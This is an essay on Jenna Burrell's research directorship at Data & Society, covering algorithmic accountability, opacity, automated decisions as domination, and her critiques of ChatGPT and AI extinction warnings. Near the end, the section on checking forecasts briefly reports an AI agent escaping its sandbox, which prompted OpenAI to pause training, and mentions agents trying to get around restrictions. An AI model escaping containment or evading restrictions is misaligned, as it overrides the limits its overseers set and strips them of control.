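# Jenna Burrell at Data &amp; Society: Research Direction and Views on AI

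## The directorship and the institute's research, 2021 to 2024

Jenna Burrell is a sociologist of technology who became director of research at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute in New York, in August 2021 and had left the post by late April 2024. The institute studies how data-driven systems, automation and AI affect the people who live and work with them. The researcher danah boyd founded it in 2013. By October 2022 it had about forty staff, according to Data & Society (2022), and Janet Haven was its executive director. Burrell came from the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. She had a first degree in computer science and a doctorate in sociology, and had written a book about young people in Ghana's internet cafes.

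The institute specializes in sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it. For example, an engineer evaluating an app that home care workers use to clock in might check whether it records the right time and place. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask who wrote the attendance rules, what happens to a worker's pay when the phone loses its signal, and whether the client still feels free to leave the house.

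Much of that research supports algorithmic accountability, which means making those who build or use an automated system explain its effects, answer for them and repair harm. For example, if a company used software that ranked female job applicants below equally qualified men, the company would have to find that out, admit it, and do something for the women it turned away.

### A one-year post that ran longer

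Data & Society designed the director of research job to rotate. According to *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role*, it wanted to bring in senior, tenured academics for limited periods so that successive directors would come from different disciplines. The first was the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute, who started in January 2019. Burrell was to follow for one year, on leave from Berkeley, through August 2022. In the same announcement, Data & Society opened the search for her successor, who would start that fall and stay for two or three years.

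No successor started that fall. Data & Society's *Job Opportunity* (2022) shows that the institute was still advertising the job in late July, and Burrell still had the title in a letter from Haven dated September 21, Data & Society's *Our Critical Moment* (2022). Data & Society's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) also uses the title for Burrell in connection with work published in 2023. Burrell therefore stayed on in the role, though the reason is not on record. Burrell's leave from Berkeley also seems to have become a departure, since the institute's later biographies refer to the professorship in the past tense.

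The end date is less certain. Burrell was director in June 2023, but a contributors' list dated April 24, 2024, in Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024), describes Burrell as an affiliate who had "previously served" as director, so the change came at some point in the ten months between. Staff nominate affiliates, senior leadership approves them, and their status is reviewed every year, according to Data & Society (2025).

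According to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Jenna Burrell*, Burrell oversaw the whole research program as director and was responsible for its rigor and integrity. Those are a manager's and editor's duties, and they don't mean that she wrote the department's publications or even chose the research questions.

### The plan through 2024

In a September 2022 letter, Haven launched a three-year strategy. The institute would concentrate on groups other than the big technology companies, namely governments, communities and social movements, which it saw as having their own power over how technology is designed and governed. In one strand of work, on the "datafied state", it would study what happens when governments run on data and automated decisions. In another, it would study who gets to take part in governing algorithms and whether taking part changes anything. It would also argue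 publicly against techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems by itself.

Three programs carried out much of the institute's research. AI on the Ground, under Jacob Metcalf, examined AI systems in use and how to assess their effects. Labor Futures used ethnography to study technology at work, and Trustworthy Infrastructures, founded by Amrute, worked with marginalized groups on how people build trust online. The MacArthur Foundation describes all three as programs that "evolve over time".

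Burrell's influence is clearest in the work on the datafied state. Burrell and Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the institute, had presented it as a research agenda in April 2022, five months before the strategy came out. In *Conversations on The Datafied State*, Burrell and Singh (2022) asked how datafied the state already was and how anyone could find out. In the letter, Haven also drew on an article by Burrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade for the idea of a "coding elite", whose values are hidden behind the supposed objectivity of algorithms. Metcalf, Singh and three coauthors had laid the foundations of the accountability work in 2021, before Burrell arrived.

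### Assessing harm in advance

The institute opened its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023. Speaking to Semafor that month, Metcalf compared algorithmic impact assessments to the assessments of environmental damage that real estate developers often have to make before they build. Several bills in Congress and the states would have put a similar duty on technology companies, but Metcalf thought nobody knew how to carry it out. Without tested methods, Metcalf said, the companies would "get to grade their own homework".

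The lab's job was more to work out those methods than to publish assessments. Data & Society (2023) acknowledged that an assessment does not prevent harm by itself and cannot foresee every consequence, but said that it gives people a document to argue over. Burrell was director of research when the lab launched. Tamara Kneese, who had worked on sustainable software at Intel, joined that July to lead the project, and Data & Society (2023) lists Metcalf, Singh and Meg Young as the rest of the team.

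The team ran pilots with government bodies, nonprofits and companies, using participatory action research, in which the people a system will affect help frame the research questions as well as answer them. In September 2024 the team reviewed the pilots in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024). Almost every pilot had taken far longer than planned. One product changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop with community members. In another pilot, staff at the partner organization lost their jobs partway through. In one city, residents wanted to learn about AI as well as evaluate a system for the city. Some partners said that involving outsiders let them slow or reject a project, but the team also worried about making harmful systems look respectable, and it refuses to certify any system as safe.

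A practical guide followed, based on 18 months of pilots. Data & Society says an organization without a large technical team can still assess a system through focused conversations with the people it will affect. That seems plausible for a city agency that wants to understand those effects. But the team's review dealt mostly with how hard such work is to organize, and it did not measure how much harm was avoided. The partners had also agreed to take part, so the method may not work with a company that is reluctant to examine its systems.

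### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for hiring or promotion. On paper, an employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor compare its results by race and gender every year, post the audit publicly, and notify applicants.

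For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the documents required of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices from 13, about 3 percent.

The researchers say that nobody can know whether the 95 percent of these employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other considerations such as human judgment. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Two firms could use the same program but weigh its scores differently, and only one would need an audit. An employer that posted nothing might use no such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might have kept an audit private on its lawyers' advice.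 *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, which leaves outsiders able to count only the employers that comply.

Nearly all the posted audits reported selection ratios above 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a lower ratio between one group's selection rate and that of the most-selected group suggests possible discrimination. If half of male applicants advance and only 35 percent of women do, for example, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool deserves a closer look. The city's law doesn't forbid a lower ratio, but it requires employers to publish it, which could invite a lawsuit. The fines for not publishing are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' estimate, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Employers with low ratios therefore have good reason not to publish. The study could not show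 that they withheld audits for this reason, but it did show that the published audits are not a representative sample of the tools in use.

Burrell did not write the paper. Metcalf and Briana Vecchione were its two authors from the institute, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the project as joint work with Cornell University and Consumer Reports. The analysis covers the law's first five months, up to about the end of 2023, when Burrell may still have been director. Judging by Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), a first version was out by February 2024. The paper followed in June, after Burrell had left. The institute's work on the law won a best paper award that year at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

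The law relies on complaints from job seekers, who can rarely tell whether software screened them, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

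### Watching home care workers

The institute's labor research dealt with people who were already employed. Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, pays for home care for many older and disabled people. Their care workers have to check in several times a day through an app, under a system called electronic visit verification. The app tracks their location and, in some versions, confirms their identity biometrically. The system's promoters say it prevents fraud and waste.

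In *Electronic Visit Verification*, Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher in Labor Futures, examined how the app affected care itself. Mateescu interviewed twenty workers and service recipients across the country, along with advocates and activists, and found that the system was based on a poor understanding of how home care works and placed extra, unacknowledged burdens on both workers and clients. Because care workers spend the day with their clients, an app meant to track the workers also tracked the clients. Mateescu describes an atmosphere of "ambient criminalization", in which disabled and older people began to limit their daily activities.

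Twenty interviews can show how such an effect comes about, but not how common it is among everyone on Medicaid home care or whether the app prevents enough fraud to be worth having. The report dates from 2021, and Burrell took over in August of that year, so Mateescu had probably done much of the research before then. Burrell did not write or edit it. Mateescu returned to the subject in a 2024 journal article, *Working against the Clock*.

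### Generative AI at work

Generative AI, which includes models such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code from a prompt, became a more prominent labor issue in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over its use. In response, Labor Futures held three public talks, on January 18, February 8 and April 18, 2024. Data & Society's *Generative AI's Labor Impacts* (2024) lists call center workers, coders, therapists and performers among the participants, along with researchers and journalists. The talks were discussions and produced no findings of their own. Burrell may have left before the last one.

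*Getting Beyond the AI Existential Crisis* (2024), an essay Data & Society published ahead of the series, illustrates the series' approach. It focuses on who profits from what workers have already produced, rather than on whether AI will replace them. In one example, call centers gave their staff automated replies that an AI model had assembled from the staff's own past answers. In another, someone used AI to make an Asian fashion model look white in a photograph, which deprived the model of the exposure that the job depends on.

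The fullest version of that argument, *Generative AI and Labor* (Nguyen and Mateescu, 2024), is a primer published in December 2024, three months after the next director's appointment, so it does not count as work of Burrell's directorship. Aiha Nguyen, who directs Labor Futures, and Mateescu expected the largest effects on workers to come from software that companies install, rather than from chatbots that people choose to use. In their account of what such software automates, experienced call center workers know how to calm an angry customer, often without being able to explain how. Transcripts record the words they use, a model learns the pattern, and the company can then pass it on to a beginner. They argued that "creativity" is the wrong word for what the model has learned.

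In the primer, Nguyen and Mateescu were skeptical that AI would cause mass unemployment. They wrote that past forecasts of it had not come true, and that AI more often changes how work is organized and whose work counts as valuable. The failure of earlier forecasts is weak evidence about a newer technology, though, and they did not rule out job losses. They noted that chatbots built to guide call center workers could one day replace them, and that Nevada planned to have Google's AI decide appeals over unemployment benefits in minutes instead of hours. In their account, AI that helps workers can easily come to replace them, depending on who controls the technology and who has a choice about using it.

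### Government as customer and regulator

State governments had bought the home care app from private firms and then used it to police people who depend on the state. *Keywords of the Datafied State* is about arrangements like this. It is the one large project of these years that carries Burrell's name. Burrell edited the collection with Singh and Patrick Davison, the institute's associate director of research, and wrote the introduction with Singh. Haven had promised in the letter that it would appear by September 2023. It came out in April 2024, after Burrell had become an affiliate, but the seminars and workshop behind it date back to 2022.

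Burrell, Singh and Davison edited *Keywords of the Datafied State* to understand how algorithms become part of government, why people trust or doubt public data systems, and what this means for democracy. They commissioned essays on the words that officials, scholars and critics use, and thirty-one contributors wrote fifteen entries. "Bureaucracy" and "counterdata" each have two entries, by different authors, because the editors did not think such words should have a single definition. They also encouraged academics to write with people who knew the subject from working in a government office or opposing one. For instance, a coordinator who helps people after their release from prison wrote the entry on data about prisoners in Pennsylvania with three others.

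In the introduction to *Reimagining the State in a Data-Driven World*, Burrell and Singh (2024) start from a conflict of interest in which a government can be both the technology industry's biggest customer and its strongest regulator. They then concede that states have always relied on data. Counting people is part of how a state comes to exist, and the word "statistics" first meant the study of facts about states. This raises the question of what has changed.

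Their answer draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force and described bureaucracy as an impersonal system of rules. More data can strengthen either one. Burrell and Singh do not assume that a stronger state is bad, since a government might use its force against an unelected power such as the technology industry. More often, especially in the United States, they see the state and private firms joining up, which extends the government's reach over the population but leaves it less able to uphold public values. One contributor, Youngrim Kim, describes South Koreans who, out of patriotism and duty, helped officials and companies build COVID-19 surveillance, and argues that only a Western reader would expect citizens to resist.

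A collection like this offers cases and vocabulary, but it cannot show how often suppliers capture governments or whether regulation weakens as public contracts grow. Still, of all the projects here, it is the best guide to what Burrell wanted the institute to study. Burrell's other work from this period, which covers opacity and domination and includes a journal issue on AI and power edited with Metcalf, follows the same line of thought.

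### The institute under Marwick

Data & Society (2024) announced on September 11, 2024, that Alice Marwick would be the next director of research. Marwick, a communication scholar known for work on disinformation and online privacy, was to widen the research agenda, mentor the research staff and find new ways to reach the public. The announcement includes no fixed term, and Marwick still holds the post.

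The labor program continued with little interruption. It held a workshop on generative AI and the value of work in May 2025, published a study of how Black workers in Atlanta are being trained for AI, and planned a new project across several industries for 2026, according to Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype*. The impact lab also continued, with Young taking over from Kneese, who left to lead a new climate program, according to ADM+S's *Data and Society project announcement*.

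Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* (2025) groups the research into three themes: democracy in the age of AI, technology's effects on people and climate, and worker power. Marwick leads the democracy theme, which now includes the questions about automated decisions and public institutions that were previously under the datafied state. Climate research has grown the most, with studies of wildfire prediction in California and AI infrastructure in rural Pennsylvania.

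The institute's view of its role has also changed. In 2023 it said it aimed to "advance public understanding" of technology. In its 2025 strategy, it keeps its commitment to evidence but aims to use that evidence to "build power" for social, economic and environmental justice, and it writes of moving power away from "tech oligarchs". The sharper tone cannot be attributed to the change of research director alone, because Haven was executive director throughout and had already written in 2022 that society could not leave its future to the platforms.

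## Accountability, opacity and domination

Burrell's best-known article came out in January 2016, more than five years before the directorship. It is about opacity, which is when people affected by an algorithm cannot find out how it reached its result. Someone whose loan application is rejected can hardly point out a mistake in the formula without knowing it, so opacity hinders accountability.

### Why algorithms are opaque

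In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell looked at systems that sort and rank, such as spam filters, credit card fraud detection, search engines and credit scores. She separated three causes of their opacity, each of which needs a different remedy: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at scale.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity to deal with. A credit-scoring company may hide its formula so that competitors can't copy it and borrowers can't game it. But the company knows how the formula works, so a legislature can make it disclose the formula to the public or to an independent auditor who inspects the code in confidence.

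Disclosure helps much less with technical illiteracy. If a city published the code of the program that assigns children to schools, most parents could not read it. The remedy is education, which is slow. It helps if some journalists and advocates learn to read code on everyone else's behalf.

Machine learning can be opaque even to experts with full access. A programmer who wrote a spam filter by hand would give it rules, such as blocking messages that ask for bank details. A machine learning system instead adjusts the weights on thousands of words until it sorts a set of example messages correctly, and those weights need not match any reason a person would give. Burrell also described a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognize an 8 by its two loops, but the network doesn't break the task into shapes like that. Burrell suggested addressing this kind of opacity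 by using simpler models, testing a system's results without having to understand its inner workings, and keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have since made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced the steps behind some of a model's answers, but got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Such work in 2025 and 2026 has helped researchers with full access to a model more than it has helped people who are turned down because of a model's output.

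According to a summary by DataEthics, Burrell concluded that no single method would be enough to investigate opaque systems and called for computer scientists to work with people from other fields. But someone could understand a system perfectly and still have no say in it, and this problem became the subject of Burrell's later work.

### From fairness to domination

At Berkeley, Burrell co-directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group, which brought together faculty and students from across the campus, according to her Data & Society profile. In 2019 she and several coauthors studied tweets about "the Twitter algorithm". Some users complained that it was unfair, especially to conservatives. Others were trying to control it, often for good reasons, as one of the coauthors recounts in *Do users control the algorithms?*. Making the algorithm treat everyone alike would not have given this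 second group what they wanted.

Burrell developed the point in *Automated decision-making as domination*, a paper in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), the First Monday special issue Burrell edited with Metcalf. Burrell started the paper before the pandemic, struck by how many people were talking about algorithmic fairness. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Burrell said that fairness usually meant distributing a resource "so that everyone gets a fair chunk of it".

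The paper begins from the observation that most research on algorithmic fairness is about allocative fairness, the right distribution of a good, such as loans or jobs, among people or groups. Burrell's explanation is partly sociological. Computer scientists can turn an allocative definition into a formula, measure an algorithm against it and publish the improvement. Reviewers with the same training recognize that as a contribution and students learn to produce more of it, so the preference persists. This seems right, but the law probably matters too. American discrimination law has long compared outcomes between groups, as in the four-fifths rule, and companies that fear lawsuits want tools that do the same.

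In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, like Burrell, traced fairness metrics to ideals of distributive justice and argued that they miss injustices built into the structure of a society. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) accepts that researchers have linked the metrics to distributive justice but finds the link too simple. Because real systems make errors, it argues, a fairness metric should address how those errors fall on different people as well as what the ideal distribution would be.

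Burrell next argues that a focus on allocation leaves out who decides, relying mainly on the philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young described residents of a rural Massachusetts town who organized against a hazardous waste plant. They objected that state law had given them no power to refuse it, which is a different complaint from having received too much waste. Young argued that power is a relation between people, so philosophers who treat it as one more good to distribute misunderstand it. Young defined domination as institutional conditions that prevent people from taking part in determining their actions or the conditions of those actions. Young distinguished this from oppression, which consists of institutional constraints on people's ability to develop and express themselves.

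A defender of distributive justice could answer that a say in decisions is one of the things a society can distribute. John Rawls, an influential theorist of distributive justice, put equal basic liberties first, including the liberty to participate in politics. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) count six rival conceptions of justice, two of which concern the distribution of rights, liberties and capabilities. They cite Burrell's paper in connection with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and show that each conception would lead to a different system. On a purely market view, for example, the software would put a price on liberty, much as cash bail does. So Burrell's argument works better against the usual fairness metrics, which measure the distribution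 of loans or jobs but rarely of influence, than against distributive justice as a whole.

Burrell then says that automation can take away people's self-determination. She found this the "most alarming" trend in AI, and told Hendrix that the essential question was when and where people should accept it. If losing self-determination is the main harm, injustice is better understood as domination, which means being subject to decisions or conditions that one has no part in setting and cannot effectively contest.

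Scholars have taken Young's ideas, and the complaint about fairness, in other directions. Kasirzadeh uses Young's account of structural injustice, in which the ordinary actions of many people and institutions combine to leave a group vulnerable, often without a single wrongdoer. Others have applied the concepts of oppression and domination to data-driven systems generally. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) propose replacing fairness with "algorithmic reparation", meaning repair and redress for harm. This is closer to what Burrell's institute means by accountability, but it addresses harm already done, while Burrell is mainly concerned with who has a say beforehand.

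### A benefits office

Suppose a government agency uses software to decide applications for a housing benefit. The agency receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and the software approves 60 from each. No applicant can learn the decision rule, help set it or contest a result.

The system is fair by the simplest allocative test. It approves 60 percent of each group, so the ratio between the rates is 1.0, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

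An allocative critic could still find unfairness by examining errors as well as approval rates. Suppose 75 applicants in one group and 60 in the other meet the legal conditions for the benefit, and 60 in each group are approved. At least 15 eligible people in the first group, one in five of those who qualify, are then refused, while the second group may have no wrongful refusals. The equal approval rates would hide an unequal distribution of errors, the kind of problem that *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* puts at the center of algorithmic fairness.

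Suppose the agency fixes the software so that it approves exactly the 75 and the 60 who qualify. If the legal conditions are reasonable, an allocative critic has little left to object to. Burrell would still object because the applicants, though they got the right answers, depend on an agency that they can neither question nor influence. If the agency began to count a spare room as income next month, they would find out only when their payments stopped.

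The domination account is also incomplete, because it doesn't settle who should get the benefit. Applicants could help write a rule, understand it fully and have every right to appeal, and the rule could still provide too little or exclude a minority that lost the vote. To treat people justly, the agency would have to distribute the benefit fairly as well as avoid dominating applicants. Young's theory allows for this, since Young thought distribution mattered but that philosophers were wrong to treat it as the whole of justice.

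### Burrell's remedies and the European rule

Burrell's remedies apply before, during and after a system's design, and many of them need no change to the algorithm. In the interview with Hendrix, Burrell first suggested user research, which she knew from an earlier interest in user-centered design. The benefits agency could watch claimants fill in the form to learn which questions they misunderstand. It could also let claimants' groups help decide what counts as income, build in a way for people to report errors, and have a person review disputed refusals. The legislature could forbid software from making certain decisions.

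By Young's definition, user research, participation and human review differ greatly in how much they reduce domination. Designers learn more about claimants from user research but stay in charge, so it can improve a system without reducing domination. Participation reduces it more, provided the participants can change the rule. Human review helps someone contest a result, but only after the agency has set the rule.

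As an example of review, Burrell cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she said required a "human fallback". Article 22 is stronger than that in some ways and weaker in others. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorizes it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, as it might for a benefits agency, that law must include its own safeguards.

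The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule still applies if a bank employee signs off on the decision. In February 2025 the court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure behind an automated decision. A company that claims trade secrets has to show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

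That was still the position at the start of 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree before it became law. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, had already loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most significant automated decisions if people can contest them and get a human to intervene, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data.

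Even the stricter European rule covers only part of what Burrell wants. It can help an individual claimant overturn a refusal, but it gives claimants no role in writing the conditions for the benefit.

### Whether software can free people from officials

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation in government can reduce domination. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, in which domination requires an agent who can intentionally and arbitrarily interfere with someone's choices. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time.

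Laws limit that sort of power, but the person who applies them usually has some discretion. In Sparks and Jayaram's example of police searches, a democratic legislature may have set the standard of "reasonable suspicion", but the officer on the street largely decides what it means. A caseworker deciding a borderline housing claim has similar power, so the claimant has good reason to be polite. Software has no will or moods, so flattering it is pointless. It treats identical claims identically, and if its rules are clear, people can plan around them.

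This is a serious problem for any argument that automation itself takes away self-determination, because a claimant at the mercy of a bad-tempered official already had little of it.

But Sparks and Jayaram recognize that software can simply carry out the will of the people who commission it, as when a bank automates its loan decisions. Customers don't choose the bank's officials, can't contest the result and may not accept the reasons behind it, so the software just encodes the bankers' interests. To reduce domination, they argue, an automated system needs to be under the control of the people's representatives, open to challenge, and based on factors that everyone can accept. The benefits system fails at least the second condition, and nobody outside can judge the third because they can't see the system's rule. Burrell can therefore accept much of their argument and reply that any reduction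 in domination comes mostly from these conditions, most of which she is already asking for.

Burrell's 2016 article also provides a reply to Sparks and Jayaram, who say that people could better anticipate decisions "if the system were sufficiently transparent". A published formula that adds up income and rent might meet that condition, but a machine learning model might not, because even its engineers may not know the reasons for its decisions. A claimant could find such a model harder to predict than a caseworker.

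The two sides also define domination differently. Pettit's definition requires an agent who dominates, while Young's requires only institutions that shut people out. Sparks and Jayaram discuss the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, whose view is closer to Young's. She imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower men as well as women, but would face effective punishment only for attacking a man, so in her view only the women are dominated. If she is right, a system of rules can dominate people without anyone's ill will, and replacing the caseworker with software doesn't necessarily help. Sparks and Jayaram answer that people who care about equal status should still favor automation, because software can't act in bad faith or be anyone's social superior. They are right about the software, but the agency that runs it can still act in bad faith and hold a superior position.

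Sparks and Jayaram are also uneasy about their own conclusion. People can blame an official, who may feel the blame. They can criticize a program, but it makes no sense to blame it, and its designer can often say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that a democratic community needs this kind of mutual judgment. It seems important for accountability, which requires somebody to answer for the decision. Automation under their conditions could still protect claimants from petty officials, so Burrell's argument is best read as a case against systems that don't meet those conditions, rather than against automation in general.

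### When review is a formality

The other difficulty is human review. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that human supervision is the key to sound automated decisions. But an official with 200 files to check in a day may approve whatever the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded from the available evidence that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also warned that these policies make flawed systems look legitimate. Review would then be worse than useless, because the agency could point to it whenever anyone complained.

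A right to appeal can be just as empty. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) reports interviews with people who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok. The platforms' automated appeals left them feeling disempowered, and transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers. Social media accounts differ from housing benefits, and interviews can't show how often appeals fail, but these interviews do show that people can be able to file an appeal without being able to contest the decision.

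Part of the answer is to make the review real. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. The benefits agency could go further by giving reviewers enough time, showing them the claimant's evidence before the software's recommendation, and publishing how often they overturn it. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers were rubber-stamping or that the software was good, so the agency would have reason to test them with some files containing known errors.

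The better reply is that Burrell never relied on review alone. If claimants help set a rule, fewer of them should need exceptions to it. If nobody can meaningfully review a certain kind of decision, that is a reason not to let software make it. Burrell gave policymakers similar advice in 2024. She told Hendrix that if a technology is so complicated that only technologists can regulate it, "perhaps we shouldn't be using it in so many domains."

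## Generative AI and warnings of human extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early February Burrell was advising journalists on how to use it. In *The Benefits and Pitfalls of ChatGPT for Journalists*, Cemaj Hochstein (2023) reports that Burrell told an International Center for Journalists webinar that the chatbot could simplify the abstract of an academic article before a reporter interviewed its author. She said it could also suggest more interview questions in the reporter's style or put a finished draft into Associated Press style, and that reporters with only basic English could ask it for a version they could follow. She added that reporters should check everything it produced.

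Burrell had tested ChatGPT on a subject she knew. It listed well-known academics when she asked for experts in data science, but when she asked for Ghanaian experts, none of the people it named were real. Burrell blamed a "data void". A language model predicts likely words, and a Ghanaian surname followed by the name of a university is likely whether or not such a professor exists. So the model is least reliable about places with little written about them online, where a foreign editor is also least likely to notice a mistake.

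Burrell also objected that OpenAI had trained the model on journalists' published work without paying them, and had done the same to artists with its image generator, DALL-E. She doubted that copyright law was "up to the task".

### Autocomplete and its limits

The webinar was fairly favorable to ChatGPT, but an essay by Burrell, published on February 9 by the American journalism institute Poynter (2023), was less so. Burrell wrote that pictures of brains and robots, and headlines about a program that had "learned" to argue, encouraged people to think that AI acts on its own and hid the people who write the training data, moderate content, fix errors and even steer robots along city streets. Burrell advised readers to "think of autocomplete" instead of Shakespeare, preferred "statistical optimization" to "machine learning", and objected even to saying that ChatGPT "writes".

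She also wrote that ChatGPT could not do research, fact-checking or copyediting "at a minimally adequate level", which is hard to reconcile with advising reporters to run their drafts through it. Her judgment was fair for fact-checking at the time. When Grace Abels tested ChatGPT for Poynter that May, it was inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

Some of this advice still applies, because models still produce false information and reporters still have to check it. ChatGPT can now search the web, which helps with a question about Ghanaian data scientists, but only if the search finds the right pages. When the search service came out in late 2024, Alex Mahadevan, also at Poynter, found that it left out *New York Times* articles and seemed to favor publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. Some publishers now get paid through those deals, though the money doesn't necessarily reach their reporters.

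Burrell thought ChatGPT "unlikely to ever come close to human capabilities" because it and similar tools were designed without common sense and symbolic reasoning. That prediction has held up poorly. By November 2026 OpenAI's general models were designing new proteins by reasoning about them and writing code. "Autocomplete" describes how such models learn from text, but it was a poor guide to what they could learn to do. The warning against treating them as people doesn't depend on that prediction, because the company behind even a very capable program, not the program, should answer for its mistakes.

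### The 22-word statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives of the leading AI companies signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, as did many academics.

Burrell (2023) replied a week later in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*. She borrowed the idea of the "proximate future" from the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the technology industry veteran Genevieve Bell. They had noticed that people who build technology keep describing a future that is about to arrive, which distracts everyone from the present and excuses the builders from responsibility for it. Dourish and Bell were writing about the promise that sensors and tiny computers would make life easy, but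 Burrell reported that there were still chores even though she owned a wifi-connected washing machine.

Burrell thought a frightening vision of the future could serve the same purpose as a rosy one. Nobody can disprove a danger that is always in the future, and attention to it distracts from racial bias in facial recognition, invasions of privacy and the exploitation of the workers who build AI systems. She also thought that the warning suited signatories like Altman, who was resisting regulation in Europe, and that technologists had a poor record of predicting the future.

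### Checking a warning about the future

Burrell called the imagined threat "ultimately unfalsifiable". That is a fair criticism of the 22-word statement, which gives no date, probability or mechanism. But the signatories were ranking a risk, and one could say the same of the threat of nuclear war. Few people would ignore that threat just because nuclear war hasn't destroyed humanity.

More specific warnings can be shown to be wrong. A forecast that AI will do something by 2028 is wrong if AI hasn't done it when 2029 arrives. Researchers can also test a conditional forecast, such as "an agent trained in this way will try to get around its restrictions", without waiting for a catastrophe. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from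 its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. People who worry about losing control of AI had expected incidents like this. If years of testing had turned up none, they would have had reason to worry less.

A model escaping from a sandbox is still very far from causing human extinction, and no test covers all the steps in between. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Similarly, finding a dangerous ability in a test doesn't show how much damage it would do outside the test. The evidence for extinction risk is therefore indirect, but that doesn't mean such evidence can't exist.

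Burrell also undercut this premise herself, because she went on to list forecasts that had failed.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later signed the 22-word statement, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years have now passed. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent. There is still a shortage, with 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals that followed Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse.

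Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images. He was closer to right about that. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some draft a preliminary interpretation. But even with better image analysis, radiologists would still consult with other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures, and Medicare and Medicaid would still pay for a scan only if a licensed physician did the final reading.

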